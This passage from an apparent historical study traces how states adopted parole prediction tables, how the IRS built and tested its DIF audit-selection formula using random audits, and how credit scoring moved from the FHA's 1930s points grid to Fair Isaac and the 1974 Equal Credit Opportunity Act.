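The counts of adopting states come from different writers, but they fit together.

| Date | States using prediction tables in parole decisions | Who reports it |
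|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1 | Harcourt |
| 1954 | 1 | Schuessler |
| 1961 | 2 | Harcourt |
| Mid-1970s | 2 | Sapir |
| 1980s | 4 | Prindle Institute |
| 2004 | 28, or 72 percent of states with active parole | Sapir |

California is hard to classify in this count. Harcourt says that the state adopted an actuarial model, the base expectancy score, whose first version used only four factors. Wenk explains that researchers designed such tables as a baseline for evaluating prison programmes. If a group of parolees did better than its score predicted, the programme might have helped. A state could therefore calculate scores for years without showing them to its parole board, and a count of adopters has to exclude this research use.

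According to a survey of sentencing law that Harcourt cites, 25 jurisdictions had adopted parole guidelines by 1996. Guidelines do not always include a prediction score, so 25 is probably an upper limit on the number with tables at that date. As a rough check, this is consistent with the estimate that tables reached a majority of parole states between 1995 and 1998.

### Why other boards held back

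Harcourt argues that officials wanted prediction from the start but that scarce resources delayed it. The evidence from the early years supports him well. California started parole around 1893 but had no state parole officer until 1914, and it took another fifteen years to assemble a field staff. Illinois adopted Burgess's system soon after the legislature had given its board more members and money. Harcourt's view also explains why officials relied on clinical judgement at first, since a board without time to read a file cannot compile statistics from it.

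Money explains much less of the delay after 1933. In 1939 Illinois ran its prediction work with three sociologists and actuaries, plus clerical help. Washington State could have afforded that in the 1950s, when it was paying a larger number of experts to do case studies. By 1955 its two main prisons each had a unit with two sociologists, a clinical psychologist, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist, who studied every new arrival for six weeks. The state held fewer than 2,500 prisoners.

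Norman Hayner, in *Sentencing by an Administrative Board* (1958), described how the Washington board used those studies. His account is revealing because he was a sociologist who had earned his doctorate at Chicago in 1923, when Burgess taught there. He served on the board for more than five years and chaired it from 1955 to 1956, alongside a journalist and a former police chief. The papers he lists for each case include letters from relatives, the prosecutor's account and psychological reports, but no prediction score.

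The board set the minimum term for everyone the courts sent to prison. A hearing usually took ten or twelve minutes. Members had read the file beforehand and used the interview to judge whether the man accepted blame for his crime. After he left, each member proposed a term, and they compromised if they disagreed. A young man who had snatched a purse after gambling away the money for the fuel bill got fifteen months. An experienced armed robber got nine years. The law classed both crimes as robbery, but Hayner thought the difference between a nuisance and a menace justified the gap.

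In a sample of 1,626 cases, the judge, the prosecutor and the board all favoured the same term only 29 percent of the time. Prosecutors wanted the board to honour their bargains with defendants, and one threatened to bring charges against the board when it refused. A fixed score would have given board members a neutral answer to such pressure, but less room to negotiate.

Public anger could outweigh predicted risk in parole decisions. Hayner knew from a California study of 8,954 parolees that men who had killed someone had the lowest violation rate of any group, 17.3 percent, compared with 49 percent for all the men. But he added that murder shocks the public conscience and that people wanted killers punished severely. A board member who released prisoners strictly by risk would have had to release many murderers before cheque forgers. The board had found it useful to have a former editorial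 writer as a member because he could judge how the public would react.

In another 1958 article, Hayner wrote that the reasons parole boards were slow to use prediction scores included sensitivity to public opinion and a firm belief that every case is unique. His account of the hearings supports both points. It is one man's testimony about one state, and as a sociologist he may have noticed resistance that a budget officer would have attributed to cost. Still, Washington's staffing is hard to reconcile with cost as the only explanation, and the tables' modest accuracy gave sceptical members a respectable reason to refuse them. In 1962, more than thirty years after Burgess, Lejins wrote that the choice between tables and the case study was still the central dispute in the field.

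### Race and eugenics in the early tables

Stevenson and Cox trace the tables to eugenic criminology, the theory that most crime comes from a class of people born inferior. Believers saw the indeterminate sentence as a way to sort prisoners. Boards would quickly release "normal" men who had slipped and hold the supposedly incorrigible for as long as the law allowed, which would also keep them from having children. A score that ranked prisoners by risk suited that purpose.

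Burgess and Laune both belonged to the American Eugenics Society. Vold chaired a Minnesota committee that in 1939 raised the possibility of wider sterilisation. Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a version of the prediction table for young men at Pontiac in 1931. He gave "black marks" for unfavourable traits, which included being Black, coming from a Black community and returning to one. Burgess's private notes show that his own neighbourhood factor had two categories for Black districts.

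The link to Burgess's scoring is less direct. He explained crime mainly by conditions in the city, and he published no violation rates by race. By nationality, recent immigrants such as Italians and Poles had the lowest violation rates, and the Irish, British and Germans had the highest. His method therefore favored some of the people eugenicists most distrusted. Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because the early authors seldom said outright that they wanted to identify born criminals. They also accept that a judge who predicts by intuition may hold the same beliefs.

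Their most telling observation was that almost every factor in the score described the prisoner on the day of his sentence, and only his record of punishments in prison reflected how he had behaved since. Under the law, the board had to judge whether a man had reformed, but his score could hardly change if he had. This also gave boards a practical reason to object, because they wanted prisoners to believe that hard work in prison would bring release closer.

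Race remained an explicit factor after Burgess's generation and was one of the four items in California's first base expectancy score. Neither Schuessler in 1955 nor Lejins in 1962 listed it among the disputed points. They wrote about weights, outdated tables and the merits of the case study, so objections to race probably did little to slow adoption in those years.

### The federal Salient Factor Score

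The federal parole authority adopted the Salient Factor Score in the 1970s, roughly four decades after Sanders had tested prediction tables on federal prisoners. Peter Hoffman and James Beck, who described the score in 1974, chose Burgess's method of simple addition because staff could easily calculate the result in the field. The version that Harcourt describes had seven factors, and a higher total meant a better prospect on parole.

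| Factor | Most points |
|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 3 |
| Prior imprisonments | 2 |
| Age at first commitment | 2 |
| Current offence did not involve car theft or cheques | 1 |
| No earlier parole revocation | 1 |
| No history of opiate dependence | 1 |
| Recent work or full-time schooling | 1 |

A prisoner's earlier record accounted for eight of the 11 points. The score no longer used social type, neighbourhood, father's nationality or race. According to Harcourt, the main trend in the history of these tools is that designers kept dropping facts about a person's background until criminal history dominated. The change made the score easier to defend and to calculate, but it did not give prisoners any way to improve their score while in prison.

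The federal authority used a grid with the score on one side and the seriousness of the offence on the other. Each cell gave a customary range of months to serve, and officials could depart from it if they gave reasons. Researchers had derived the ranges from the board's past decisions, so the grid preserved much of what members already did. It also took account of how much punishment the crime deserved, which Burgess's table had left out. A board like Washington's would have found the grid much easier to accept than a percentage alone.

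### Why parole shrank as prediction spread

Hayner noted that candidates for governor of Washington had criticized the parole board in 1940 and again in 1956 over unequal sentences for the same crime. By the 1970s the complaint had become national. In response, some states kept their boards and used guidelines and scores to try to make decisions consistent, while others took the release decision away from boards.

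Maine abolished parole in 1975. California ended it for most prisoners in 1977, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective*, and Illinois followed later in the decade, although it had used prediction longer than any other state. Minnesota, Oregon and Washington wrote parole guidelines, then replaced them with guidelines for judges. Congress chose sentencing guidelines for federal courts in 1984, and in 1994 it offered states billions of dollars in grants whose conditions included eliminating parole. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Recommendation 10* attributes the changes in 16 states partly to concern that boards decided arbitrarily and partly to parole's reputation for leniency.

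The same dissatisfaction that led some boards to adopt scores led to the closing of others. Illinois's use of parole prediction ended after more than forty years because the state no longer had parole decisions to make. After abolition, the new sentencing guidelines relied heavily on criminal history, so courts considered at sentencing much of what the scores had measured for parole hearings.

### Present use and the PATTERN tool

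About two-thirds of states still have parole release. The Council on Criminal Justice counts 34 that use it to set release dates for most people entering prison. The Prison Policy Initiative counts 35 with some discretionary parole, including California, which still holds thousands of hearings a year, and Louisiana, which abolished nearly all of it in August 2024. By contrast, Mississippi, one of the two states without a parole law in 1925, has widened parole for nonviolent offenders, and by 2017 Illinois was among the states considering a return to it, according to *The Future of Parole in America 2017* (2017).

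That survey found that most paroling authorities use guidelines or risk tools, but only as advice. Wenk wrote in 1979 that officials' own estimates were still more common in practice than actuarial tables. Formal adoption has therefore gone from rare to normal in about forty years, but board members still make the final decision, as they did in Illinois in 1933.

The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, ordered the Department of Justice to build a system for assessing every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The department published its tool, PATTERN, in July 2019, and the Bureau of Prisons had scored the whole federal prison population by January 2020, 13 months after the law passed. Parole boards had been free to ignore Burgess's work for decades, but the law required the bureau to use a score and set a deadline.

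PATTERN places prisoners in four categories, from minimum to high risk. Prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, unless their offence excludes them. Those in the minimum and low categories can generally use the credits to move sooner to a halfway house or home confinement, or to begin supervised release up to a year early. The tool counts misconduct in prison and completed programmes along with age and criminal history, so people can lower their scores while in prison. No parole board hears these cases. For prisoners who qualify, the risk category helps determine by rule how soon they leave prison, a much stronger role than Illinois gave Burgess's table.

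## Tax audit selection by formula

Burgess's parole table took about thirty years to spread from one state to a second. The US tax agency, the IRS, adopted a formula much faster. It began collecting the data in 1962 and was using the formula to choose returns for audit by 1969.

### Reading returns by hand and by computer

In 1960, IRS staff still chose returns for audit by reading them. Hiniker, who worked for the agency, reports in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, written about twenty years after the formula was developed, that staff could not read every return and did not judge them uniformly. According to *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspectors who oversee the IRS, sorting returns also took hundreds of the most experienced examiners away from auditing each year.

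In 1963 the IRS began moving the first reading of tax returns to computers, and it finished in every region by 1967. *The Impact of Computers on Federal Income Taxation* (Spece, 1969) describes programs that applied between 36 and 50 criteria. The agency kept the details secret, but *Business Week* worked out some of them. The programs picked out high incomes, occupations often paid in cash, deductions above the norm for the taxpayer's income, and sudden changes, such as a middle-aged man claiming a new child.

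The computer could check every return, but it flagged far more than the agency could audit, so staff had to review the flagged returns by hand. The IRS then tried ranking returns by the number of criteria they met. Hiniker says this worked much better, but it treated all criteria as equally important and unrelated to one another. A return that met three minor criteria would rank above one that met two serious ones.

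These counts followed a fixed rule, but they were not yet an actuarial method because nobody had derived the rule from past audit results. In 1967, when the IRS was still combining programmed criteria with manual screening, 40 percent of its 3.1 million audits led to no change in tax.

### Why the audits had to be random

The IRS already had the results of about three million audits a year, but they were unsuitable for building a formula because staff had chosen those returns for looking suspicious. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, gives an example. Suppose the IRS flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable donations. Half of these returns have valid receipts attached, so staff audit only the other half and find that those taxpayers overstated their donations by 25 percent on average. An analyst who sees only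 the audit results would conclude that flagged taxpayers as a group overstated by 25 percent. If the two halves claimed similar amounts, the true figure is 12.5 percent.

Ordinary audits would also provide little information about the kinds of returns that staff had always passed over. If staff had missed a common form of evasion for years, a formula built on their audits would be based on few examples of it.

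The IRS solved this problem with the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), which it started in 1962. The program first covered unpaid accounts and missing returns, then the accuracy of filed returns. To measure accuracy, the IRS drew a random sample of individual returns filed in 1964 and audited each one intensively, whether or not it looked suspicious. It then used the results to develop its formula.

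Later rounds of random audits covered about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years. By the time Erard wrote, the IRS was also doing more than 700,000 ordinary audits of individual returns a year, or about forty for every random one. The random audits were still the better basis for a formula because they included returns that nobody suspected.

Burgess's parole records had the same gap, but a parole board could fill it only by releasing prisoners at random. The IRS filled its gap by auditing taxpayers at random, which wasted some staff time and greatly annoyed honest taxpayers.

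### How the formula scores a return

The statistician Ronald Fisher had developed the discriminant function in the 1930s as a way to sort cases into groups using several measurements at once. The IRS wanted to separate returns that needed an audit from those that did not. Its formula, DIF, has this form:

score = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

Each x is one item on the return, such as an amount of income or a deduction, and each λ is that item's weight. The IRS did not use the reported dollar amounts directly because Fisher's method works best when values follow a bell curve. Incomes do not follow one because a few are very large, and many items are zero on most returns.

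So the IRS replaced each amount with a likelihood ratio. Analysts divided the possible amounts into about ten zones. For each zone, they divided the percentage of returns needing audit that fell into it by the percentage of returns not needing audit that did. Hiniker illustrates the calculation with invented figures for one item.

| Reported amount | Returns needing audit | Other returns | Likelihood ratio | Points at a weight of 2.0 |
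|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251–300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376–450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $451 and over | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A taxpayer who reports $210 falls into a zone that contains 20 percent of the returns that needed an audit and 8 percent of the others. The ratio is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.50, which is multiplied by the item's weight of 2.0 to add 5.00 points to the score. A taxpayer who reports $500 gets 0.40 points. The computer looks up each item's points in a table like this one and adds them.

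The same calculation works for non-monetary facts. In another of Hiniker's invented examples, one region accounts for 18 percent of the returns needing audit and 8 percent of the others, so filing there has a ratio of 2.25.

Hiniker notes that adding up the ratios without weights would sort returns reasonably well. But items on a tax return tend to go together, so a plain sum would count much of the same information twice. Homeowners, for example, often deduct both mortgage interest and property tax. The weights correct for this overlap.

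The analysts also had to decide which items to include. *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, 1979), written for the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, reviews the procedure. The IRS started with about 200 items and discarded those that differed little between the two groups of returns or had too little data, which left about 100. A computer program then repeatedly dropped the three least useful items until 25 remained. Staff also tried forcing particular items in or out and compared the result with an outside contractor's formula. They kept whichever version found more tax and led to fewer audits that left the tax unchanged.

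Each class of taxpayer had its own formula. The IRS had once tested a single formula for all individuals, and it picked mostly people with high incomes. Auditing them takes longer and requires the most skilled staff, and the agency worried that other taxpayers would become careless if they never faced an audit. With separate classes, officials decided how many audits each income group received, and the formula only ranked taxpayers within a group.

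### A second formula and a test on 13,000 returns

The IRS had enough staff to audit only the highest-scoring returns, so the order of the rest mattered little. But most taxpayers are honest, and their returns dominated the data. The analysts therefore used their first formula to discard the lowest-scoring 40 to 60 percent of returns, then built a second formula from those that remained.

This improved the ranking of the highest-scoring returns by 10 to 15 percent. The second formula also ranked those returns correctly on its own, so the computer did not have to run both. A third stage might have helped further, but too few honest returns were left in the data to build one.

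The IRS then tested the formula against its older methods, which were the programmed criteria, the count of criteria met and manual review. Analysts took 13,000 returns from an earlier year that nobody had reviewed and used each method to select 10 percent, or about 1,300 returns, for audit. Auditors examined every selected return, and the formula was the best at finding large tax changes. Hiniker does not say by how much.

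This resembled the contest that Hollerith won before the 1890 census. An auditor can find out what a taxpayer owed on almost any return, so every method of selecting returns can be tested against the same answers. A parole board, by contrast, cannot find out whether the men it keeps in prison would have reoffended if released.

### Dating the start: 1969 or 1971

Sources give both 1969 and 1971 as the year the IRS adopted DIF. Spece, writing in 1969, says the IRS was already using the formula that season on individual returns with incomes under $10,000 and planned to add higher incomes in fiscal 1970. Hiniker dates "full implementation" to 1971, and TIGTA also gives 1971. The earlier date marks the first routine use, since the IRS was already choosing part of its ordinary workload with the formula, and the later date marks full use.

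| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's paper, 1936 | First routine use, 1969 | 33 years |
| TCMP begins, 1962 | First routine use, 1969 | 7 years |
| IRS completes its validation tests, 1968 | First routine use, 1969 | 1 year |
| IRS completes its validation tests, 1968 | Full use, 1971 | 3 years |

The IRS first used the method routinely one year after tests showed that it worked on tax returns. That figure understates how long adoption took, because the IRS ran the tests itself, and only after years of preparation. The seven years from the start of TCMP to routine use are a better guide for an agency that still has to collect its own data. The 33 years from Fisher's paper to routine use are weak evidence of official reluctance, because for most of that time the IRS had neither the computers nor the random audits that the method required.

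According to GAO, DIF chose about 70 percent of the returns that district offices audited, but service centres did 42 percent of all audits in fiscal 1975, mostly to correct simple errors by post. Within six years of its first use, DIF was therefore choosing about 40 percent of all individual returns audited.

### Taxpayers who had paid too much

An audit sometimes finds that a taxpayer has paid too much. In 1967 the IRS refunded $362 million to such people, about 8 percent of those it audited. When the analysts built the formula, they sorted the returns in their data by audit result and found that overpaid returns had no distinctive pattern. They left these returns out and tested the formula on them afterwards. The overpaid returns had scores at every level.

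Officials later found it politically unacceptable to build the formula only from people who owed money, because the IRS was supposed to care as much about refunds as about extra tax. The analysts put the overpaid returns back and counted any large change in tax, up or down, as a reason for an audit. Hiniker accepts that this made selection somewhat less efficient.

His invented figures can show why. Suppose a quarter of the returns needing audit are overpaid, and only 10 percent of these fall in the $201 to $225 zone, compared with 20 percent of the underpaid ones. The combined share falls from 20 to 17.5 percent and the likelihood ratio from 2.50 to about 2.19, so the item does less to separate returns that need an audit from those that don't.

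Hiniker thought that the original omission had not harmed people who had overpaid. In December 1976, GAO told Congress that overpayers were less likely to be audited than underpayers. It partly blamed a bias in the formulas, but mainly the staff who screened returns, who could not spot an overpayment by looking. Both accounts can be true if overpaid returns are spread evenly across the scores while underpaid ones cluster at the top. An overpayer then has an ordinary chance of a high score, but a lower chance than an underpayer. The IRS told GAO that it had taken steps to remove the bias, so officials had probably ordered the change by then.

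### The fight over random audits

People objected more to the random audits than to the formula. A taxpayer in the TCMP sample had done nothing to attract attention but faced a much more thorough audit than usual. Hoffman and colleagues thought the random audits gave sophisticated taxpayers a reason to be honest, because these taxpayers knew they could be chosen however ordinary their returns looked.

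The IRS planned to examine about 153,000 returns in a new round beginning in 1995, far more than in earlier rounds. Members of Congress and tax practitioners objected to the burden on taxpayers, and Congress cut the agency's budget. In October 1995 the IRS postponed the round indefinitely, and it never took place. Suspicion of random selection continued, and GAO's *Tax Administration* (1998) counted the audits the IRS had chosen at random and profiled the taxpayers selected by their state, income and occupation.

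The last TCMP round covered returns for tax year 1988. The IRS kept using DIF, but its data on taxpayers' behaviour grew older. The IRS also had a related set of formulas for finding unreported income, first built from 1974 returns. When researchers updated these formulas in the late 1990s, the newest random audits they could use were those of 1988 returns.

*Predictors of Unreported Income* (Cyr, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2002) tested these formulas without new audits. Eleven experienced agents read the full files for the same 400 returns, half with scores in the top 2 percent of their class and half from the bottom 50 percent, without knowing which were which. A majority of agents suspected unreported income in 122 of the 200 high-scoring returns and 40 of the 200 low-scoring ones. The agreement was substantial, but it shows only that the formulas often matched agents' opinions. The 1960s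 test on 13,000 returns was better because auditors had found out who actually owed more.

Random audits returned under a new name, the National Research Program (NRP). Its first sample, of about 46,000 individual returns, covered tax year 2001, 13 years after the last TCMP sample. To make the process easier for taxpayers, IRS staff first checked returns against records the agency already held, and they audited only a small part of the sample line by line. By October 2006, the DIF formulas were based on NRP data, according to the agency's manual (IRS, 2006).

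The new programme still takes a lot of staff time. In fiscal 2016 it took 22 percent of the time that revenue agents, who handle the more complex audits, spent on individual returns in the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed. Most of these audits look like a poor use of time if judged by the tax they bring in, so the programme is vulnerable to cuts when budgets shrink. Without it, the IRS would have to score taxpayers with a formula fitted to how people behaved in earlier years.

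### How well the formula finds unpaid tax

Hoffman and colleagues reported the IRS's own comparison of DIF with random selection and perfect selection, which would audit exactly the returns with the largest errors. The figures are the average change in tax per audited return.

| Class of return | Share audited | Random choice | DIF | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbusiness, low income | 1.3% | $36 | $230 | $745 |
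| Nonbusiness, medium income | 1.5% | $93 | $802 | $1,800 |
| Nonbusiness, high income | 11.7% | $2,178 | $9,460 | $15,312 |
| Business, low income | 2.0% | $230 | $940 | $3,265 |
| Business, medium income | 2.4% | $345 | $2,755 | $5,512 |
| Business, high income | 12.6% | $1,662 | $5,781 | $10,590 |

DIF found between 3.5 and 8.6 times as much as random choice, and between 29 and 62 percent of what perfect selection would have found. It was much weaker at ranking the best candidates. Among the returns that scored high enough for an audit, the rank correlation between score and tax change was only 0.13 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because a discriminant function separates two groups and does not estimate how much anyone owes. Two returns can also look identical on paper when only one taxpayer has the receipts.

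Forty years later, Treasury inspectors found the same weakness. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) examined 3,430 individual returns that the IRS received in 2015 and chose by DIF. The inspectors divided the returns in each of 11 classes into four bands by score. In seven classes, the highest-scoring band did not produce the highest average assessment.

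The IRS objected that the period was too short, that four bands were too few and that a few extreme cases could distort the averages. In response, TIGTA added audits and used 20 bands. The top band then did not rank first in nine classes, or in seven when TIGTA limited the effect of extreme cases.

This finding is less damaging to the formula than it sounds. If the scores were useless among audited returns, the highest-scoring of 20 equal bands would come first in about one class in 20. After the correction for extreme cases, it came first in four classes out of 11, far more than chance would explain. According to the IRS, the audited returns also came almost entirely from the top 2 or 3 percent of scores, so the inspectors were comparing very high scores with slightly lower ones. Their results show that the formula ranks returns poorly within that group, but not that it fails to find the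 group.

The 2020 report examined whether the IRS could find better cases in other ways. In fiscal 2014 to 2018, DIF supplied 45 percent of the roughly one million individual audits by the division's field staff. They produced $15,185 each on average, which put DIF eighth among the ten sources of audits. The random NRP audits produced $5,952 each, so DIF audits produced about 2.6 times as much as random ones. That ratio was lower than in the 1970s comparison, although the two sets of audits covered different mixtures of taxpayers.

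Simple rules did better than DIF for some taxpayers. The inspectors looked at sole proprietors who reported no business receipts and a loss of at least $100,000. Audits of 1,142 such returns produced an average of $53,183 per return. When the loss was smaller, the average was $9,422, well below DIF's. Three regional projects aimed at sole proprietors raised between 11 and 55 percent more per hour than DIF audits, although in two of them the average assessment per return was lower.

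The inspectors wanted a national project on the large losses, but the IRS refused, saying it already covered these taxpayers well and had to balance yield against coverage. The comparison also puts DIF at some disadvantage, because the IRS assigns staff to its other priorities first and DIF audits get the remaining time. Still, the regional results suggest that a rule aimed at one known problem can work better than a general score. The programmed criteria of the 1960s were rules of this kind, but for the newer projects the IRS had audit results showing which rules worked.

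### Machine learning and the older formula

The IRS has known for decades about possible replacements for DIF. In 1993 its researchers tried combining the formula with decision trees, which split returns into groups by one characteristic after another. They expected slightly more tax but also more audits that ended with no change. In 1994 a task force tested neural networks, the family of methods behind most current AI, and found that they performed worse than DIF, cost more and were harder to monitor. In 1999 methods from outside the agency raised the average assessment in three of four classes, but the researchers wanted to test them on later returns first.

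According to the 2020 inspection, the IRS then went about 13 years without comparing DIF with other techniques, until it approved money for a new study in March 2019. The formula lasted partly because any replacement had to beat a method that already worked and that the agency knew how to run. The early neural networks could not. Later models might have, but the IRS made little effort to test them.

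The IRS has since begun using machine learning in a limited part of audit selection. In September 2023 it announced that it would audit 75 of the largest US partnerships, chosen with the help of machine learning. In 2024 GAO reported that the agency was also using AI models to choose returns for a smaller NRP sample, and that it had not finished documenting the models. This could make random audits cheaper. But if a model selects more of the returns it rates as likely to be noncompliant, statisticians must know each return's chance of selection and correct for it, or the data will have the bias that TCMP was designed to avoid.

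The IRS still uses DIF alongside newer tools. Its manual's instructions for ordering returns include both DIF and ROADS, a system for matching returns to available staff that the agency was introducing around 2020. Over half a century, the IRS has updated DIF's data and weights but kept the same basic method.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, instead compares tax returns with other records. Its Connect system, in use since about 2010, links returns to data from banks, property registers and other sources, and flags people whose wealth or spending does not fit their declared income. The authority also investigates a random sample of taxpayers, but mainly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Connect can start finding cases once the records are linked, without years of random audits, and a mismatch between records is easier to explain to a taxpayer than a high score from a secret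 formula. But Connect can miss income that leaves no trace in outside records, such as cash payments. Random audits are more likely to find that income because they include people whose records raise no suspicion.

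## Credit scoring in government lending and insurance

The IRS developed a formula for its own work, but credit scoring began with private lenders. The US government adopted credit scoring decades later as an insurer and backer of those lenders' home loans, after Congress had already regulated the method. A federal agency had used its own points system since the 1930s, but it was based on opinion rather than records of who had repaid.

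### Turning answers into odds

A lender builds a scorecard by comparing the applications of past borrowers who repaid their loans with those of borrowers who defaulted. The figures below are invented, for a lender whose customers repaid nine loans for every one they defaulted on.

| Answer on the application | Share of repaid loans | Share of defaulted loans | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
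| Owns home | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 40 |
| Rents | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 4 |
| Two years or more in job | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 28 |
| Under two years in job | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Has repaid an earlier loan | 50% | 25% | 2.00 | 40 |
| No earlier loan | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 8 |

The ratio is the likelihood ratio that the IRS used. To estimate an applicant's odds of repaying, the lender could multiply 9 by the ratio for each answer. But retail clerks filled in the early cards by hand, and they could add more easily than they could multiply, as Poon (2007) explains in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On this card every 20 points doubles the odds, and each answer gets an extra 20 points so that the clerk never has to subtract:

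points = 20 + 20 × log₂(ratio)

An applicant with 60 points has the average odds of repayment, 9 to 1. An applicant who rents, has held a job for five years and has repaid an earlier loan gets 4 + 28 + 40 = 72 points. The extra 12 points multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 12/20, or about 1.5, which raises them to 13.6 to 1, a default risk of 6.8 percent.

Managers then choose a cut-off score. If a repaid loan earns $60 and a default costs $300, the lender needs five repaid loans to cover each default, so it breaks even at a score of about 43. A renter with a steady job but no earlier loan scores 40 and is refused, although about 82 percent of such people would repay.

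A real scorecard, like the IRS formula, also needs weights that correct for overlapping answers. The lender's files have the same gap as Burgess's because they cover only the applicants it accepted.

### The government's points system of the 1930s

Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 1934 to insure private lenders against default on home loans. Its staff judged applications from all over the country, and the agency wanted different examiners to reach the same answer. The FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) already gave instructions on risk rating, and the 1938 manual sets out the full method.

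For an owner-occupied house, staff rated 27 features in four groups. Three groups covered the property, the location and the borrower. The fourth, the "mortgage pattern", combined those three ratings with the terms of the loan. For each feature, an examiner marked either "reject" or one of five grades, each worth a fixed number of points. A "reject" on any feature, or a total below 50 out of 100 in any group, ended the application.

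The mortgage pattern gave more points to cautious loans. A loan of less than 60 percent of the property's value earned 20 points, while one of 75 percent or more earned 6. The weakest of the three other ratings could add at most 27 points, the middle one 22 and the strongest 16, so a weak location hurt an application more than a strong borrower could help it.

This was not an actuarial method by the definitions used for the parole and tax cases. The agency said the weights "were fixed by a large number of experienced mortgage men", and it hoped later research would correct them. It also advised examiners to form an opinion of a whole group of features and then check it against the individual features. An examiner who worked in that order could choose marks that added up to the opinion he already held.

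Race was part of the location rating. "Protection from adverse influences" was worth up to 20 points, and the valuer had to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby. The agency told staff that a neighbourhood stayed stable only if the same social and racial classes kept living there. Restrictions in property deeds could raise the rating, as could hills or highways that kept other groups out. The agency told valuers not to hesitate to reject a location with little protection, so an applicant with a good income could lose the loan because of who lived nearby.

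Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing finance in 1968, thirty years after that edition. The FHA's grid is the earliest points system in this case, and it shows that scoring can make officials' decisions more consistent without making them more accurate or fair.

### From Durand's study to a score for everyone

The first known statistical study of credit scoring is David Durand's *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing, Technical Edition* (1941), written for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Durand compared samples of good and bad instalment loans and tested several credit-rating formulas. In an appendix, he applied discriminant functions, five years after Fisher introduced them and 28 years before the IRS began using them routinely. The study found that women were better risks than men.

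Poon doubts that Durand's study influenced the scoring systems that came into use, because several retailers, mail-order firms and finance companies began scoring independently, some reportedly in the 1940s. At Spiegel's, a mail-order company in Chicago, teams of women did the work in the 1950s with punched cards and 42-pound calculators.

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956, and the firm turned credit scoring into a product. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders and received one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St Louis. By 1958 they had installed the first commercial scorecards at American Investment, one for the St Louis area and another for the rest of the state. Two years later they had a system for the lender's 800 offices.

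Each scorecard took a lot of manual work. Analysts travelled to loan offices and photographed handwritten ledgers, and women working at home coded the entries for a few cents per application. The analysts had to decide what counted as a bad loan, because some lenders called a loan bad after one missed payment and others after several. A scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop and worked only for the lender whose files it came from, because the same person could have quite different odds of default at two lenders.

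A mortgage agency that dealt with thousands of lenders could not have used such cards, but the credit bureaus had records on borrowers everywhere. In the late 1970s Fair Isaac began building scorecards from bureau data alone, at first making a separate card for each client. Its founders had long believed that only custom cards were good, but clients persuaded the company to build one card per bureau for all lenders to share. The company's consumer site, myFICO, dates the general-purpose FICO score to 1989.

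### The 1974 law and Regulation B

Private lenders had been using scorecards for 16 years when Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974. The act barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, so they could no longer use Durand's finding that women were better credit risks. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules for applying the act, known as Regulation B.

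Congress treated age differently from the other traits because it has a real connection with credit history. A lender may give points for age, but only in a system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B sets four conditions:

- The data must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- The purpose must be to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
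- Whoever builds and validates the system must use accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it if it stops predicting well.

Any other system counts as "judgmental", even if it uses numerical scores. The FHA's 1938 grid would have failed the first condition because its weights were based on opinion. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only to assess something relevant to credit, such as how close an applicant is to retirement.

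Even a sound scoring system must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as any younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 30 to people in their fifties, a 70-year-old must get at least 30, even if the data would support fewer.

Lenders must also explain refusals. They generally have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give the specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. They cannot simply say that the score was too low. One method that regulators accept compares the applicant's points on each question with the average. On the invented card, the refused renter was 21 points below average on housing and 15 below on earlier loans, but 6 above on time in the job, so the letter would cite renting and the lack of an earlier loan. A loan officer who refused the same person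 on instinct would have to work out the reasons afterwards.

### Did the law spread scoring?

Some accounts credit the act with spreading scorecards, because scorecards gave lenders a legal defence. The argument has some force. A lender with a validated card could show a court the data and the rule, and that the rule treated everyone alike, whereas a lender that relied on hundreds of loan officers had to defend each decision. Also, only a lender with a sound statistical system could award points for age itself.

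But scoring was well established before the law passed. Fair Isaac had a nationwide client by 1960, and from the late 1960s it concentrated on screening credit applicants. Poon attributes the spread largely to the company's persistent selling. Lenders also had reasons to use scoring that were unrelated to the courts. With a scorecard, a lender could keep lending at the same level with fewer defaults, and if an applicant scored well enough on the form alone, the lender saved the two or three dollars a credit report cost.

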